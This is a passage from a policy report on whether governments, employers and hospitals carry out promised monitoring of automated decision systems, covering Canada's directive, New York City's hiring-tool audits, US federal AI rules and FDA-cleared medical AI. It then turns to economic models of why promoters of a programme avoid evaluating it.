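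These posts can't show that the model caused any of the delays or refusals. People who post about their visas are more likely to have had trouble, and staffing or the number of applications could explain the waits. In the AIA, the department rated the system's effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", reasoning that it only sorts applications and automates approvals. That rating is reasonable if being sorted into a slower group doesn't change the result and adds little to the wait. The department could test this with its own records, and publishing the answer would be more useful to applicants than the rating.

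### What the Treasury Board's reviews found

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat reviews its *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* every two years, and its reviews have twice dealt with what happens to an algorithmic impact assessment (AIA) after publication. Under the 2021 directive, departments had to update an AIA only when the system changed, so drift in the applications it received would not trigger an update.

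The third review, in 2022–23, listed periodic review among the directive's problems. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* also noted that the rules did not make clear when departments had to release an AIA and allowed them to withhold peer reviews. The report presented the policy team's views for consultation, not an official government position, but the government acted on these points. The 2023 text requires departments to review the AIA on a schedule and to release it before launch, along with the peer review or a summary of it.

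According to a French-language summary by the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, people consulted during the third review asked for a public register of automated decision systems, stronger oversight, and better AIAs that were easier to find. The AI Register appeared about three years later and partly meets the first request.

The fourth review, which began in 2024, covered seven topics, including human rights, disability and banned uses. Another topic was how to monitor whether departments follow the directive, with the stated goal to "increase and verify" their compliance. The word "verify" suggests that the Secretariat had no reliable way to check compliance five years after the directive took effect. The 2023 text supports this reading, because it made the Chief Information Officer responsible for guidance, the AIA tool and working with other governments, but did not mention checking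 compliance.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposes amendments, several of which concern monitoring. Departments would record complaints, unexpected effects and cases where officials overrode the system. They would also have to use these records and their monitoring to correct problems, which would be the first explicit duty to act on monitoring results. A senior official would approve a summary of how the use of the system was fair, effective and transparent, and the Secretariat would publish an annual digest of these summaries. The Secretariat also proposed deleting the section on the consequences of breaching the directive, because another policy already covered it.

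Departments would submit the summary before the system went into production, when nobody could yet know whether its use was fair or effective, so it would be another signed appraisal document. An annual digest of these summaries could show which departments had finished their paperwork, which would be an improvement on a list of AIAs. But it would contain no monitoring results unless departments also had to renew the summary after launch.

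The government seems to have adopted at least some of the proposals. Its May 2026 guidance refers to a reporting duty numbered 6.5.2, which is in the proposals but not in the 2023 text. The other numbers don't all match the draft, so the final version must differ in places. *SCITUS* gives 24 June 2026 as the deadline for existing systems to comply. If that is right, the revised duties have applied to them for less than six months, and it is too early to judge the results. In *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025), AIGS Canada, a group that campaigns on AI safety, had asked for continuous monitoring.

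### Monitoring that outsiders cannot see

The lack of published results does not prove that departments aren't monitoring, because subsection 6.3.2 requires monitoring but not publication. The directive aims for information to be public "where appropriate", and there are good reasons to withhold some of it. If the immigration department published how often the visa model wrongly approved each type of application, it would help people exploit the model's weak points. Test results on small groups can also reveal personal details. New York City, by contrast, requires employers to publish a summary of the bias audits of their automated hiring tools.

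The argument about fraud does not cover everything, because subsection 6.5.1 of the directive separately requires departments to publish information on how effective and efficient a system is in meeting its programme's aims. Aggregate figures, such as the number of days saved or the share of cases that officers later reversed, would rarely help a fraudster. Around the end of 2024, more than four years after departments became subject to the directive, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's web page for officials, *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*, still listed guidance on this kind of reporting as "upcoming".

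We also can't assume that Canadian departments are doing the monitoring in private. Australia's auditors found little evidence of active monitoring for most of the approvals they examined, whereas Britain's Department for Work and Pensions had done a fairness analysis but withheld it. Canadian departments could resemble either case, and may differ from one another.

The published record gives a rough count of Canada's algorithmic impact assessments (AIAs) and, for at least one system, a good description of the safeguards. It does not show how many systems should have an AIA but lack one, how many departments set a review date and met it, or whether any department changed a system because of what monitoring found. Without this information, nobody outside government can calculate how often departments carry out the monitoring they commit to.

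Some of the missing information should be easy to get. The visa system's AIA mentions bias tests, a change log and records of overrides, and Canada's access to information law lets people request government documents. Someone could request the dates of the last four bias tests without the results, which would avoid most of the objections about fraud and privacy. The department's reply would show whether it had run four tests.

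## Monitoring duties on AI in New York City, US agencies and medicine

New York City requires an employer that uses an automated hiring tool to have an independent auditor test it for bias every year and to post a summary online. Canada leaves its departments to decide how often to check a system and whether to publish the result. Researchers have found few audits in New York and cannot tell how many are missing, even though the city's rules should make a late audit easy to spot.

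US federal agencies have a looser duty to monitor the AI systems that most affect people's rights and safety, and most agencies have published nothing about how they do it. In American medicine, manufacturers and hospitals largely decide for themselves whether to check an AI product after launch.

### What New York requires of employers

New York City passed Local Law 144 in late 2021, and its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it in July 2023. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, the law lets an employer use an automated tool for hiring or promotion only if an auditor has tested it within the past year. The employer must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates. Penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

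The auditor's main task is to calculate impact ratios. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply for a job and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the impact ratio for women is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. As a rule of thumb, US employment regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median.

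Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum and does not require them to act on the result. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaching this law, though the figure might help somebody sue under federal discrimination law.

Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the city's rules also do not specify whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring process around it, or how the auditor should get access to the tool.

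### Searching employers' websites

The first attempt to measure compliance took place a few months after enforcement began. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues trained 155 students at Cornell University to act like job seekers. Between late October and early November 2023, the students spent up to 30 minutes per employer looking for audits and notices from 391 employers. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask whether the search had missed anything.

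The researchers found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%). Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, they found audits from 14 and notices from 12. Only 11 employers had published both an audit and a notice that complied with the law as the researchers understood it.

The sample was mostly employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about shops or warehouses. The students didn't apply for any jobs, so they would have missed notices emailed to applicants, which the law allows. The search is now three years old, and some employers may still have been looking for an auditor when it was done.

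### Why a missing notice need not be a breach

The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. Under DCWP's narrow definition, a tool does this only if the employer relies on its output alone, weighs that output more heavily than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways.

Suppose two employers buy the same software for scoring CVs. The first weights the score at 50%, the interview at 30% and references at 20%. The second weights the interview at 40%, the score at 35% and references at 25%. Only the first employer needs an annual audit, although the software may disadvantage the same people in both places. Neither applicants nor researchers can see the weights. The law firm Fisher Phillips notes that employers can properly regard themselves as outside the law as long as human managers play the main role.

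An employer with no audit on its website may be complying fully. It may use no such tool, or it may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition. It may also be breaking the law, for instance by keeping an audit private. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider can't tell which explanation is right.

As a result, nobody can calculate a completion rate. With 18 audits, compliance would be 90% if 20 of the 391 employers used a tool that the law covers, but 9% if 200 did. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' email, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One firm reported that it used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York, which would be an effect of the law that a count of audits would miss.

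Some employers also appear to hide their audits. According to a companion study, auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though possibly because it had stopped using the tool. In the audits that Wright and colleagues found, only nine of 386 ratios were below 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers may have mostly published favorable results.

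### Whether employers repeated the audit

The New York duty is a monitoring commitment because the audit must be repeated every year, whereas a single audit before launch would be an appraisal. Gerchick and colleagues were able to test whether audits were repeated. They spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, as many reports covered several tools or jobs.

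They found 25 reports from 2023 and a 2024 successor for 13 of them, or 52%. This is the closest available figure to a completion rate for the yearly audit. The true rate could be higher, because audits from December 2023 were not yet due for renewal when the collection ended, and employers that had stopped using their tools did not need a second audit. It could also be lower, because all of these employers had published an audit in the first year and were probably more diligent than average.

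Some of the 2024 audit reports appeared to use data from the same period as the 2023 ones. An employer could meet the yearly deadline this way without learning anything about how its tool had behaved since.

Employers often posted new audits at the same web address as the old ones, which erased the earlier results. The city keeps no central collection of audits, so Gerchick and colleagues had to save copies themselves. They recommend that future laws require employers to send every audit to the regulator and keep the old ones online.

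### How much the audits reveal about tools in use

About three-quarters of the 44 reports used historical data, meaning records of real candidates. The rules let an auditor pool these records across several employers that use the same tool, so an employer can publish an audit that covers few or none of its own applicants. Readers usually couldn't tell how much of the data was the employer's. Another 16% used test data, which the rules allow when there are too few real records. In one case, the auditor had generated the applicants' scores with a random number function, so the audit didn't measure the tool's effects on people.

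Missing information causes more trouble. In 83% of audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several audits these applicants outnumbered the rest. Auditors leave them out of the calculation. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how far this could change the results by assuming that every unknown applicant belonged to one group. If *a* known members of the group applied, *s* of them were selected, and *x* applicants are unknown, the group's true selection rate must lie between *s*/(*a* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*a* + *x*).

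Suppose the earlier example also had 20 applicants of unknown sex. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 40 out of 120 and the impact ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.67. If all 20 were women and the tool advanced them, the rate would be 60 out of 120 and the ratio would be 1. The published ratio would be 0.8 in both cases.

On this assumption, which the researchers accept is extreme, 70% of the ratios could really be below 0.8. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the known ones, the share fell to 28%. In the published figures, 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. That looks worse than the nine out of 386 in the earlier study, but the two are compatible, because an audit with dozens of ratios is counted in the 53% if just one of them is low.

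### What the state found when it checked the city

The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, reviewed DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), DCWP had examined the published audits of 32 companies and identified one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

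The 17 are potential violations, not companies, so they don't show that half of the 32 companies broke the law. The 32 were also not a random sample, because DCWP took them from lists compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCWP therefore checked only employers that had published something and that outsiders had already found. It did not check employers with nothing online, where the worst breaches would be.

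Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and stands to gain from stricter enforcement. Their account of the findings is consistent with DLA Piper's. They add that DCWP did not routinely check whether employers had done their required yearly audits or identify when each audit was due.

DCWP relied on complaints instead. In June 2025 its commissioner told the City Council that the department had not received many (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). The Comptroller's staff tested the complaints system by phoning the city's 311 helpline about hiring tools, and 75% of their calls never reached DCWP. One caller was told to complain to the employer. Few applicants would know that a tool had scored them, so a low number of complaints is weak evidence that employers were complying.

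The department had a reasonable excuse for some of this. Mayuga testified that it had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new money to enforce the law. But the Comptroller found that staff had not consulted the city's own technology office on potential violations or used the department's enforcement workbook. Wright and colleagues had thought that the law gave the department no power to investigate without a complaint, but the Comptroller concluded that it could do so and rarely did.

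DCWP accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to monitor the yearly audits and to ask for demonstrations of the tools. It declined to research why it gets so few complaints, to create a process for finding breaches that nobody has complained about, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had identified.

The department has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who took over at the beginning of 2026 and had led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission under the Biden administration. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that he has more money, more staff and a new research division, and that algorithmic decisions are among his early priorities. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now. It is too early to know whether these changes will raise the number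 of audits.

The city has also been slow to monitor its own AI. In August 2026 the Comptroller followed up on a 2023 audit of the city's technology office and found that the office had only partly implemented each of the three recommendations. According to Smart Cities Dive, it had not finished creating procedures for monitoring accuracy and bias. The city also relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to City & State (2026), although a spokesperson said the latest yearly report listed a record number.

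### The federal duty and its exceptions

Federal agencies' duty to monitor AI comes from a memorandum by the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises them. The memorandum, Vought (2025), *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, is usually known as M-25-21. The duty applies to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as people's rights, health, safety or access to benefits.

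Agencies must test these systems and have people review them periodically "where feasible". The monitoring must be able to detect changes in the system, its data or the way staff use it, and agencies must deal with any harm they find. That goes further than New York's law, which requires no action on a bad result. But M-25-21 does not require agencies to publish the results of monitoring, and it sets no interval for reassessment, so agencies set their own schedule, much as departments do in Canada.

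US agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they were monitoring their high-impact AI systems and following the other minimum practices, such as testing before launch and offering appeals. If a system did not comply, the agency had to safely stop using it.

Agencies had an earlier deadline under the Biden administration's version of the policy, and OMB extended it by a year for 206 uses of AI, according to BABL AI's *Federal Agencies Double AI Use Cases in 2024* (2024). Agencies cited difficulties such as arranging independent evaluations. Before those extensions ran out, M-25-21 replaced the old policy and gave every agency another year.

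A system can also avoid the duty, wholly or partly, in several ways:

- An agency can decide that the AI's output is not a principal basis for the decision. For uses on a list of presumed high-impact categories, an official has to put this in writing.
- The agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement on the grounds that following it would increase risk overall or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical work.
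- Pilots are exempt if they are small and short and the chief AI officer has certified them.
- National security systems and the intelligence agencies are outside these rules.

The test for high-impact AI has the same problem as New York's definition, because an agency that keeps a human formally in charge can argue that the AI isn't the principal basis for its decisions. But outsiders can see more of the federal exceptions. The chief AI officer must renew each waiver every year and report it to OMB within 30 days, and agencies had to publish summaries of their waivers by April 2026. If the use is confidential, they must still publish how many requirements they waived.

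### What agencies reported about monitoring

Agencies must publish a yearly inventory of their AI. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) includes a multiple-choice question on whether each high-impact system in full use has "a process to conduct ongoing monitoring" for harm to performance, security, privacy and civil rights. As under Canada's directive, a written procedure that nobody uses would be enough. The form has no question about when staff last checked the system or what they found.

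AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* combines the inventories of 41 agencies, which list 3,611 systems, 445 of them high-impact. For each safeguard, including monitoring, roughly seven in ten agencies gave no information, and some of the rest may have answered no.

That does not mean 70% of agencies broke the rules. Some may have no high-impact systems, and agencies don't have to answer the question for systems still in development or on trial. The inventories were also due in January 2026, more than two months before the deadline for the practices, though agencies were supposed to update them afterwards. The share of deployed high-impact systems with a blank answer would be a better measure, because a large department can have hundreds of systems and a small commission only one. The Department of Veterans Affairs reported 215 of the 445, according to Government Executive (2026).

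Nobody has yet published an audit of the answers on monitoring, but there is reason to be cautious about the inventories in general. GAO, Congress's auditor, examined 20 agencies' inventories for fiscal 2022 and found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15. Some lacked required details, and two included systems that the agencies later decided were not AI. Reporting has improved since, but changes to the form make it hard to compare one year with the next, as FedScoop found with the categories for 2024 and 2025.

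### AI in medicine

Nearly half of the federal government's high-impact systems belong to a department that runs hospitals, including software that summarises patients' clinical data. Outside the federal government, the duty to monitor medical AI is weaker. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears most AI medical devices because they are similar enough to a device already on the market, and this route does not normally require the manufacturer to study the device in use.

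*A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan et al., 2024) covers the public documents for 692 AI devices that the FDA had authorised up to 2023. Only 9% of the documents included a prospective study for surveillance after launch. The figure is now historical and may understate what manufacturers do, because a company can monitor its product without mentioning it in a summary written for clearance. Still, few buyers could have learned from those documents how anyone would check the device later.

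Much of the checking therefore falls to hospitals. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals. About 65% used predictive models, for example to identify patients likely to deteriorate. Of those, 61% had tested the models' accuracy on their own patients' data and 44% had tested them for bias. Hospitals with higher profit margins and hospitals that built their own models were more likely to have run these tests.

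Testing on local patients matters because a model trained in one hospital can do worse in another, where patients may be older or doctors may order different tests. The 61% would include a hospital that tested a model only once, before switching it on, so the share that keeps checking is probably lower. The figure is also self-reported by the hospitals.

The FDA can order a study after launch for some devices whose failure could seriously harm people. The manufacturer must begin within 15 months, and the agency lists the studies publicly and notes whether progress is adequate. When a manufacturer falls behind, the FDA usually sends a letter. In March 2019, for example, it sent warning letters to two breast implant makers, Mentor and Sientra, because their required long-term studies had lost track of too many patients or, in Mentor's case, recruited too few. Because these studies concerned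 implants, they only suggest how the agency might treat a late study of AI.

### Do self-reported answers look better than outside checks?

Of the hospitals that used predictive models, 61% reported testing them locally, while researchers found surveillance studies in only 9% of device documents. This gap doesn't show that anybody exaggerated their own monitoring, because the hospitals were describing their own tests and the documents describe manufacturers' plans.

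The federal figures do not fit this pattern, because most agencies gave no answer even though they were describing themselves and could have chosen yes without producing any evidence. An official who is unsure whether a process exists may feel safer leaving the answer blank than choosing yes, which an inspector could disprove.

New York is the only case where two bodies examined the same material and neither was reporting on itself. DCWP and the Comptroller both read the audits of the same 32 companies, and DCWP found one problem while the Comptroller found at least 17. DCWP was independent of the employers, but it lacked expertise and did not follow its own procedure. An outside check by a body that doesn't know what to look for can be nearly as reassuring as no check, and it carries more authority.

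## Economic theory: when an organisation gains from not finding out

Some New York employers paid for a bias audit of a hiring tool and then declined to publish it. An honest test can harm the people who propose or run a system more than it helps them, even when their organisation would benefit from knowing the result. Economists have studied this problem mostly in foreign aid, where donors have long argued about why so few programmes are rigorously tested.

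### Pritchett's model

Pritchett (2002), in *It pays to be ignorant*, tried to explain the shortage of rigorous evaluations, drawing on about a dozen years at the World Bank. His model centres on a promoter, whom he calls an "advocate", who wants a programme to get as much money as possible. According to a summary on the blog Pie and Policy, the promoter needs support from three groups:

- core supporters, who need little proof that the programme works, either because they are generous or because they have a stake in it, such as a delivery contract
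- a middle group, roughly the general public, who would have to pay for the programme and whom the promoter might persuade
- hard-headed economists, who set a high bar and accept only randomised trials, which offer a programme to people picked by lot and compare them with people who missed out

The promoter has a limited budget and can spend it either on a trial or on a small pilot and publicity. Suppose a charity runs a tutoring scheme. Its core supporters will back the scheme whatever it does to exam marks. The public will back it if they believe it raises marks by at least 10 points, and economists will back it if a trial shows a gain of at least 15. Publicity about the pilot would convince the public that the gain is 12 points.

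If the true gain is 6, a trial would lose the public's support without winning over any economists. If it is 11, a trial would keep the public's support, but so would publicity. A trial adds support only if the gain is 15 or more, so a promoter who expects less should choose publicity.

A less generous public demands a bigger gain, which fewer programmes could show in an honest test. The model therefore predicts that promoters will want trials only for very effective programmes. Pie and Policy gives the examples of vaccination and Progresa, a Mexican scheme that paid poor families if they met conditions such as sending their children to school.

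These results rest on the strong assumptions that the promoter cares about funding above all and already has a fair idea of how well the programme works, that the public believe a well-presented pilot, and that no funder insists on a trial. The last assumption may matter most, because a promoter who can't get funding without a trial will run one. GiveWell's *Measurement is not as common as it should be. Why?* quotes Pritchett's conclusion that, without such a demand, advocates "may choose ignorance over public knowledge of true program efficacy", even though this leaves them partly ignorant too.

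Promoters of different programmes also have a reason to protect each other. A promoter with a strong programme could gain by publicising a rival's bad results, but the rival could later do the same. Pritchett expects them all to end up keeping quiet about each other's results and agreeing that aid is good and the world needs more of it.

Pritchett did not think that expense, practical difficulty or ethical worries could explain the shortage of evaluations. His main evidence was that organisations started a huge number of them but finished and publicised very few, a loss he thought too large to be explained by bad planning. He may be right, but busy organisations abandon other things too, and he would need to know how many evaluations are lost to ordinary disorganisation. In a comment on GiveWell's post, Carl Shulman pointed out that it matters a lot whether people abandon evaluations or finish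 them and withhold the results. Registering studies publicly at the start, as in medicine, would help with the withheld ones.

Pritchett was also writing about trials, which are much harder to run than a yearly check on an AI system's error rate. His reasoning applies to the yearly check only if a bad result could lose somebody money or support.

### A worked example

Suppose a council has to decide whether to renew an AI system. Renewal costs 10 and brings benefits of 20 if the system works and nothing if it doesn't. The chance that it works is 0.7. Renewing without a check is worth 0.7 × 20 − 10 = 4 on average. The council could instead pay 0.5 for a perfect evaluation and renew only if the system works, which is worth 0.7 × (20 − 10) − 0.5 = 6.5 on average, or 2.5 more.

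The promoter is the manager whose team runs the system. The manager gains 1 from renewal, perhaps in the form of a secure budget. Without an evaluation the council is certain to renew, so the manager gets 1. With an evaluation the manager expects only 0.7. An evaluation would therefore leave the manager worse off, even though it would benefit the council, and neither is being unreasonable.

The result changes with the chance that the system works.

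| Chance that it works | Council, no evaluation | Council, with evaluation | Promoter, no evaluation | Promoter, with evaluation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.40 | 0 (cancels) | 3.5 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.70 | 4 | 6.5 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 0.98 | 9.6 | 9.3 | 1 | 0.98 |

If there is a 98% chance that the system works, an evaluation saves the council 10 in the 2% of cases where it has failed. That is worth 0.2 on average, less than the evaluation's cost of 0.5, so the council should skip it. The evaluation breaks even when the chance that the system works is 95%.

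When the chance is 0.4, the council is sceptical enough to cancel the system without more evidence, so the promoter has nothing to lose from an evaluation and both want one. The promoter resists an evaluation that the council wants only when the chance is between 0.5 and 0.95, where the council trusts the system enough to renew it but has enough doubt to make a check worthwhile.

The evaluation is also worth its cost only if the council acts on a bad result. Cancelling every failing system gains the council 3, before subtracting the evaluation's cost of 0.5. If it would cancel only one failing system in ten, the gain drops to 0.3, less than the evaluation costs. The council would have to cancel at least one in six to cover the cost. Britain's Regulatory Policy Committee found that even properly completed reviews very rarely led to changes in the rules. Arcand (2013) similarly complained that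 aid had many more rigorous evaluations than in 2006 but that policymaking had improved little, if at all, though this is a broad judgement and hard to test.

### Why promoters may prefer a weak test

A promoter who has to accept an evaluation still has reason to want an undemanding one. *Disincentive Effects of Evaluation* (Boleslavsky, Carlin and Cotton, 2019) models organisations competing for funding and finds that they prefer less rigorous evaluations than the funder would like, even when evaluation is free. In the model, a good project always passes, and rigour is the probability that a bad one fails.

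The council example shows the effect of this kind of test when the chance of success is 0.4 and the cost is ignored. A perfect test gives the promoter a 40% chance of renewal. A test that catches only 40% of failing systems passes all the working ones and 60% of the rest, which raises the promoter's chance to 76%. A system that passes has a 53% chance of working, just enough for the council to renew it, but the council's expected gain falls from 4 to 0.4. A New York bias audit that uses other employers' applicants may be a weak test of this kind, because the employer's own results might be worse.

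Boleslavsky and colleagues also found that rigorous evaluation can do harm by reducing designers' effort. When a funder can judge only the proposals, designers compete to write good ones. When an evaluation will later show which projects work, a designer can put in less effort and still win if the project happens to turn out well.

Suppose there is money for 60% of proposals. Without evaluation, each funded project in the model has an 89% chance of being good, so about 54 of every 100 proposals become good, funded projects. With perfect evaluation, at most 50 do. By the same arithmetic, the advantage of not evaluating disappears when there is money for less than half of the proposals. The model covers pilots run before a funding decision, so it is a better argument against some kinds of testing at appraisal than against monitoring a system already in use.

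### Why promoters promise monitoring and then drop it

Pritchett's model explains why a promoter would avoid a test, but not why they would promise one in writing. Timing is a likely reason. GiveWell, which reviews charities for donors, noticed that grant applications often contained sensible plans for future evaluation but rarely results from past evaluations.

Suppose a monitoring commitment raises a project's chance of approval from 0.6 to 0.8. It is then worth 0.2 to a promoter who gains 1 from approval, and it costs nothing to write. The monitoring has to be funded a year or two later, often by another team, which would have to give up, say, a second person on the helpdesk. By then the project has its approval, and the promoter may have moved to another job.

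This can happen even if the promoter fully intends to do the monitoring when writing the appraisal. Stricter rules on appraisals don't solve the problem. The British Treasury's demand for evaluation plans makes a plan more valuable to a promoter but no cheaper to carry out. Promoters would have more reason to do the monitoring if approvers checked whether they had kept earlier promises. GiveWell recommended something similar when it urged donors to reserve their money for organisations that produce results.

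A working group on the shortage of evaluations, launched in 2004, led to the Center for Global Development's *When Will We Ever Learn?* (2006). According to an essay in Boston Review, one incentive problem the group found was that staff and institutions get credit for doing things, not for learning whether they worked. For a long time, agencies judged performance mainly by the number of projects they launched and the money they spent, so a manager who delayed a launch to collect baseline data would have looked slow. According to the essay, agencies also repeatedly used evaluation money to run the projects instead.

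This career problem can arise even when a manager is certain that a system works. The manager may still skip the yearly check, because launching another system would do more for their reputation.

The working group also found that the people who pay for an evaluation get only part of the benefit. If Bangladesh evaluates a scholarship programme for girls, officials in India or Senegal can use the findings for free. For the council whose system has a 0.98 chance of working, an evaluation costs 0.5 and is worth 0.2, so the council skips it. If ten other councils use the same system and each would gain 0.1 from the result, the evaluation is worth 1.2 in total and should go ahead, but no single council has reason to pay for it.

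The economists Duflo and Kremer (2003) argued for international funding of rigorous evaluations on these grounds, and added that an evaluation often leaves the programme's promoter worse off. The argument for shared funding applies well to evaluating a new version of an AI product that a supplier sells to many customers. It is weaker for monitoring drift, which depends on local conditions. If a hospital finds that its model is getting worse because its patients have changed, other hospitals can learn little from that finding.

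The working group's other finding was similar to Pritchett's. Managers who think future funding depends on success are tempted to collect good anecdotes and avoid evaluation. If other agencies are no better, an agency gains nothing by admitting its mistakes.

### Neglect without a motive

Promised monitoring can also lapse when nobody has anything to hide. One reason rigorous evaluations are so rare, according to Duflo and Kremer, is that no one considers them their job. Australia's environment department had so few staff to check its permit conditions that it would have missed many of them however much it wanted to know the results.

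Duflo and Kremer also describe India's District Primary Education Program, then the largest education programme sponsored by the World Bank. Officials strongly emphasised monitoring, collected large amounts of data and commissioned numerous reports. But they collected the data only in participating districts, so nobody could compare those districts with others, and a before-and-after comparison meant little in a country that was changing so fast.

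Duflo and Kremer attribute this to a lack of planning. An organisation that wanted to avoid learning something would be unlikely to gather so much data. But officials chose the first districts partly because they were likely to show success quickly, and a promoter who wanted good news without a real test might have designed the programme in much the same way.

Their alternative to Pritchett's theory does not assume that the public is gullible. Suppose policymakers know that promoters pick their best-looking studies, so they treat a claimed return of 100% as 10%. If they can't tell good studies from bad ones, they will apply the same discount to an honest trial showing a return of 25% and treat it as 2.5%. Few promoters would then pay for an honest study, even if they had an excellent programme. Helping policymakers judge the quality of studies would therefore do more good than putting pressure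 on promoters.

### Promoters who ask for evidence

Some promoters seek out tests. Duflo and Kremer describe two charities, ICS Africa in Kenya and Pratham in India, that were keen to have researchers run randomised evaluations of their programmes. In Mexico, the promoters of Progresa were scholars who had moved into government. In *Scholars Who Became Practitioners*, Lustig (2011) argues that they built in a rigorous evaluation and helped to persuade politicians to keep the programme.

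Progresa fits Pritchett's model, because its promoters were confident in their design and had politicians to convince. The charities fit less well, since ICS wanted to learn what its programmes achieved as well as to share the results. But neither charity paid for its evaluations alone. The World Bank, US health institutes and the MacArthur Foundation were among the funders of the Kenyan deworming studies, and an Indian bank helped to pay for Pratham's evaluation. If many promoters who are willing to be evaluated can't find a sponsor, there may be more of them than the number of finished evaluations would imply.

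Rigorous evaluation has also become far more common since Pritchett wrote his paper. *It's All About MeE* (Pritchett, Samji and Hammer, 2013) reports that one research network, J-PAL, had 116 studies finished or under way by June 2011. But many of the new trials tested projects that researchers had set up for the purpose, so the people who wanted the trials were academics who would gain from publishing them. The increase therefore doesn't show that promoters have stopped fearing results.

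### Monitoring as a ritual

Pritchett and colleagues also write that monitoring is nearly universal in aid projects with outside funding, so a shortage of it is not always the problem. Much of it checks whether spending and procedures comply with the rules. Managers don't use the data to make decisions, so they have little reason to make sure it is accurate or on time, and its poor quality then gives them another reason not to use it.

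The same can happen with evaluation. In 2011 Raj Shah, the head of USAID, described a typical case in which two contractors went abroad for two weeks, did two dozen interviews and charged about $30,000 for a report that "no one needs and no one reads". An agency could reach a 100% completion rate by commissioning such a report for every project, while learning very little.

A promoter who fears a bad result may therefore find it easier to carry out monitoring that is unlikely to produce one than to break the promise. Monitoring can also become a ritual without that fear, if funders demand a report but don't care what is in it.

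Pritchett and colleagues suggest that project teams try several versions of a project at once and use the monitoring data to choose between them. A programme that pays families to send their children to school involves at least 11 design choices, such as who receives the money. Three options for each of 11 choices would give 177,147 possible versions, and the first one tried is unlikely to be the best. In the council example, a manager whose team tested two settings of an AI system would get 1 whichever setting won, so the manager would have no reason to avoid the test. This doesn't help if no version works and the council ought to cancel the system.

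### When skipping a check makes sense

Duflo and Kremer think that demanding an impact evaluation of every project would almost certainly be counterproductive. Some policies, such as making a central bank independent, can't be tested by their methods, and a badly designed evaluation costs money and damages credibility for little return. But they think every project needs basic monitoring to check whether it took place and whether the money went missing.

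The blog post *If you think evaluation is expensive, try ignorance* accepts that agencies could spend too much on evaluation but argues that aid was nowhere near that point. This is plausible for aid as a whole, but it doesn't settle whether to evaluate a particular project with a 0.98 chance of working.

### How to tell the explanations apart

An unmonitored system looks the same from outside whether somebody avoided the monitoring, forgot it or sensibly decided against it, but the three explanations predict different patterns.

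| Evidence | Deliberate avoidance | Neglect | Sensible skipping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which systems go unmonitored | Those that a bad result could end | Those with overstretched or changing teams | Those where no likely result would change a decision |
| Response when an outsider offers to pay for and run the check | Promoter refuses or withholds data | Promoter accepts | Promoter accepts, but the result rarely matters |
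| When monitoring stops | Often after a poor early result | When someone leaves or money runs out | At a point set in advance |
| Which finished studies stay private | Mostly the unfavourable ones | Good and bad alike | Few, as there is little reason to hide them |

The offer of a free check may be the most informative test, because it removes lack of money and time as excuses. A reminder costs less but is less conclusive. Britain's housing department has repeatedly been named in public for its overdue reviews, yet their number has not fallen, so it can't simply have forgotten them. It could still be short of staff or avoiding the results.

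Politically sensitive programmes may also go unevaluated because they are hard to measure. Chris Blattman, a development economist, has observed that evaluators tend to choose decentralised and less politically sensitive programmes, which is the pattern deliberate avoidance would produce. But GiveWell has quoted a warning that roads, dams and public-sector reforms rarely get randomised evaluations because they are so hard to randomise, and many of these are politically sensitive too. A fair test for deliberate avoidance would compare sensitive and uncontroversial projects that are equally easy to measure.

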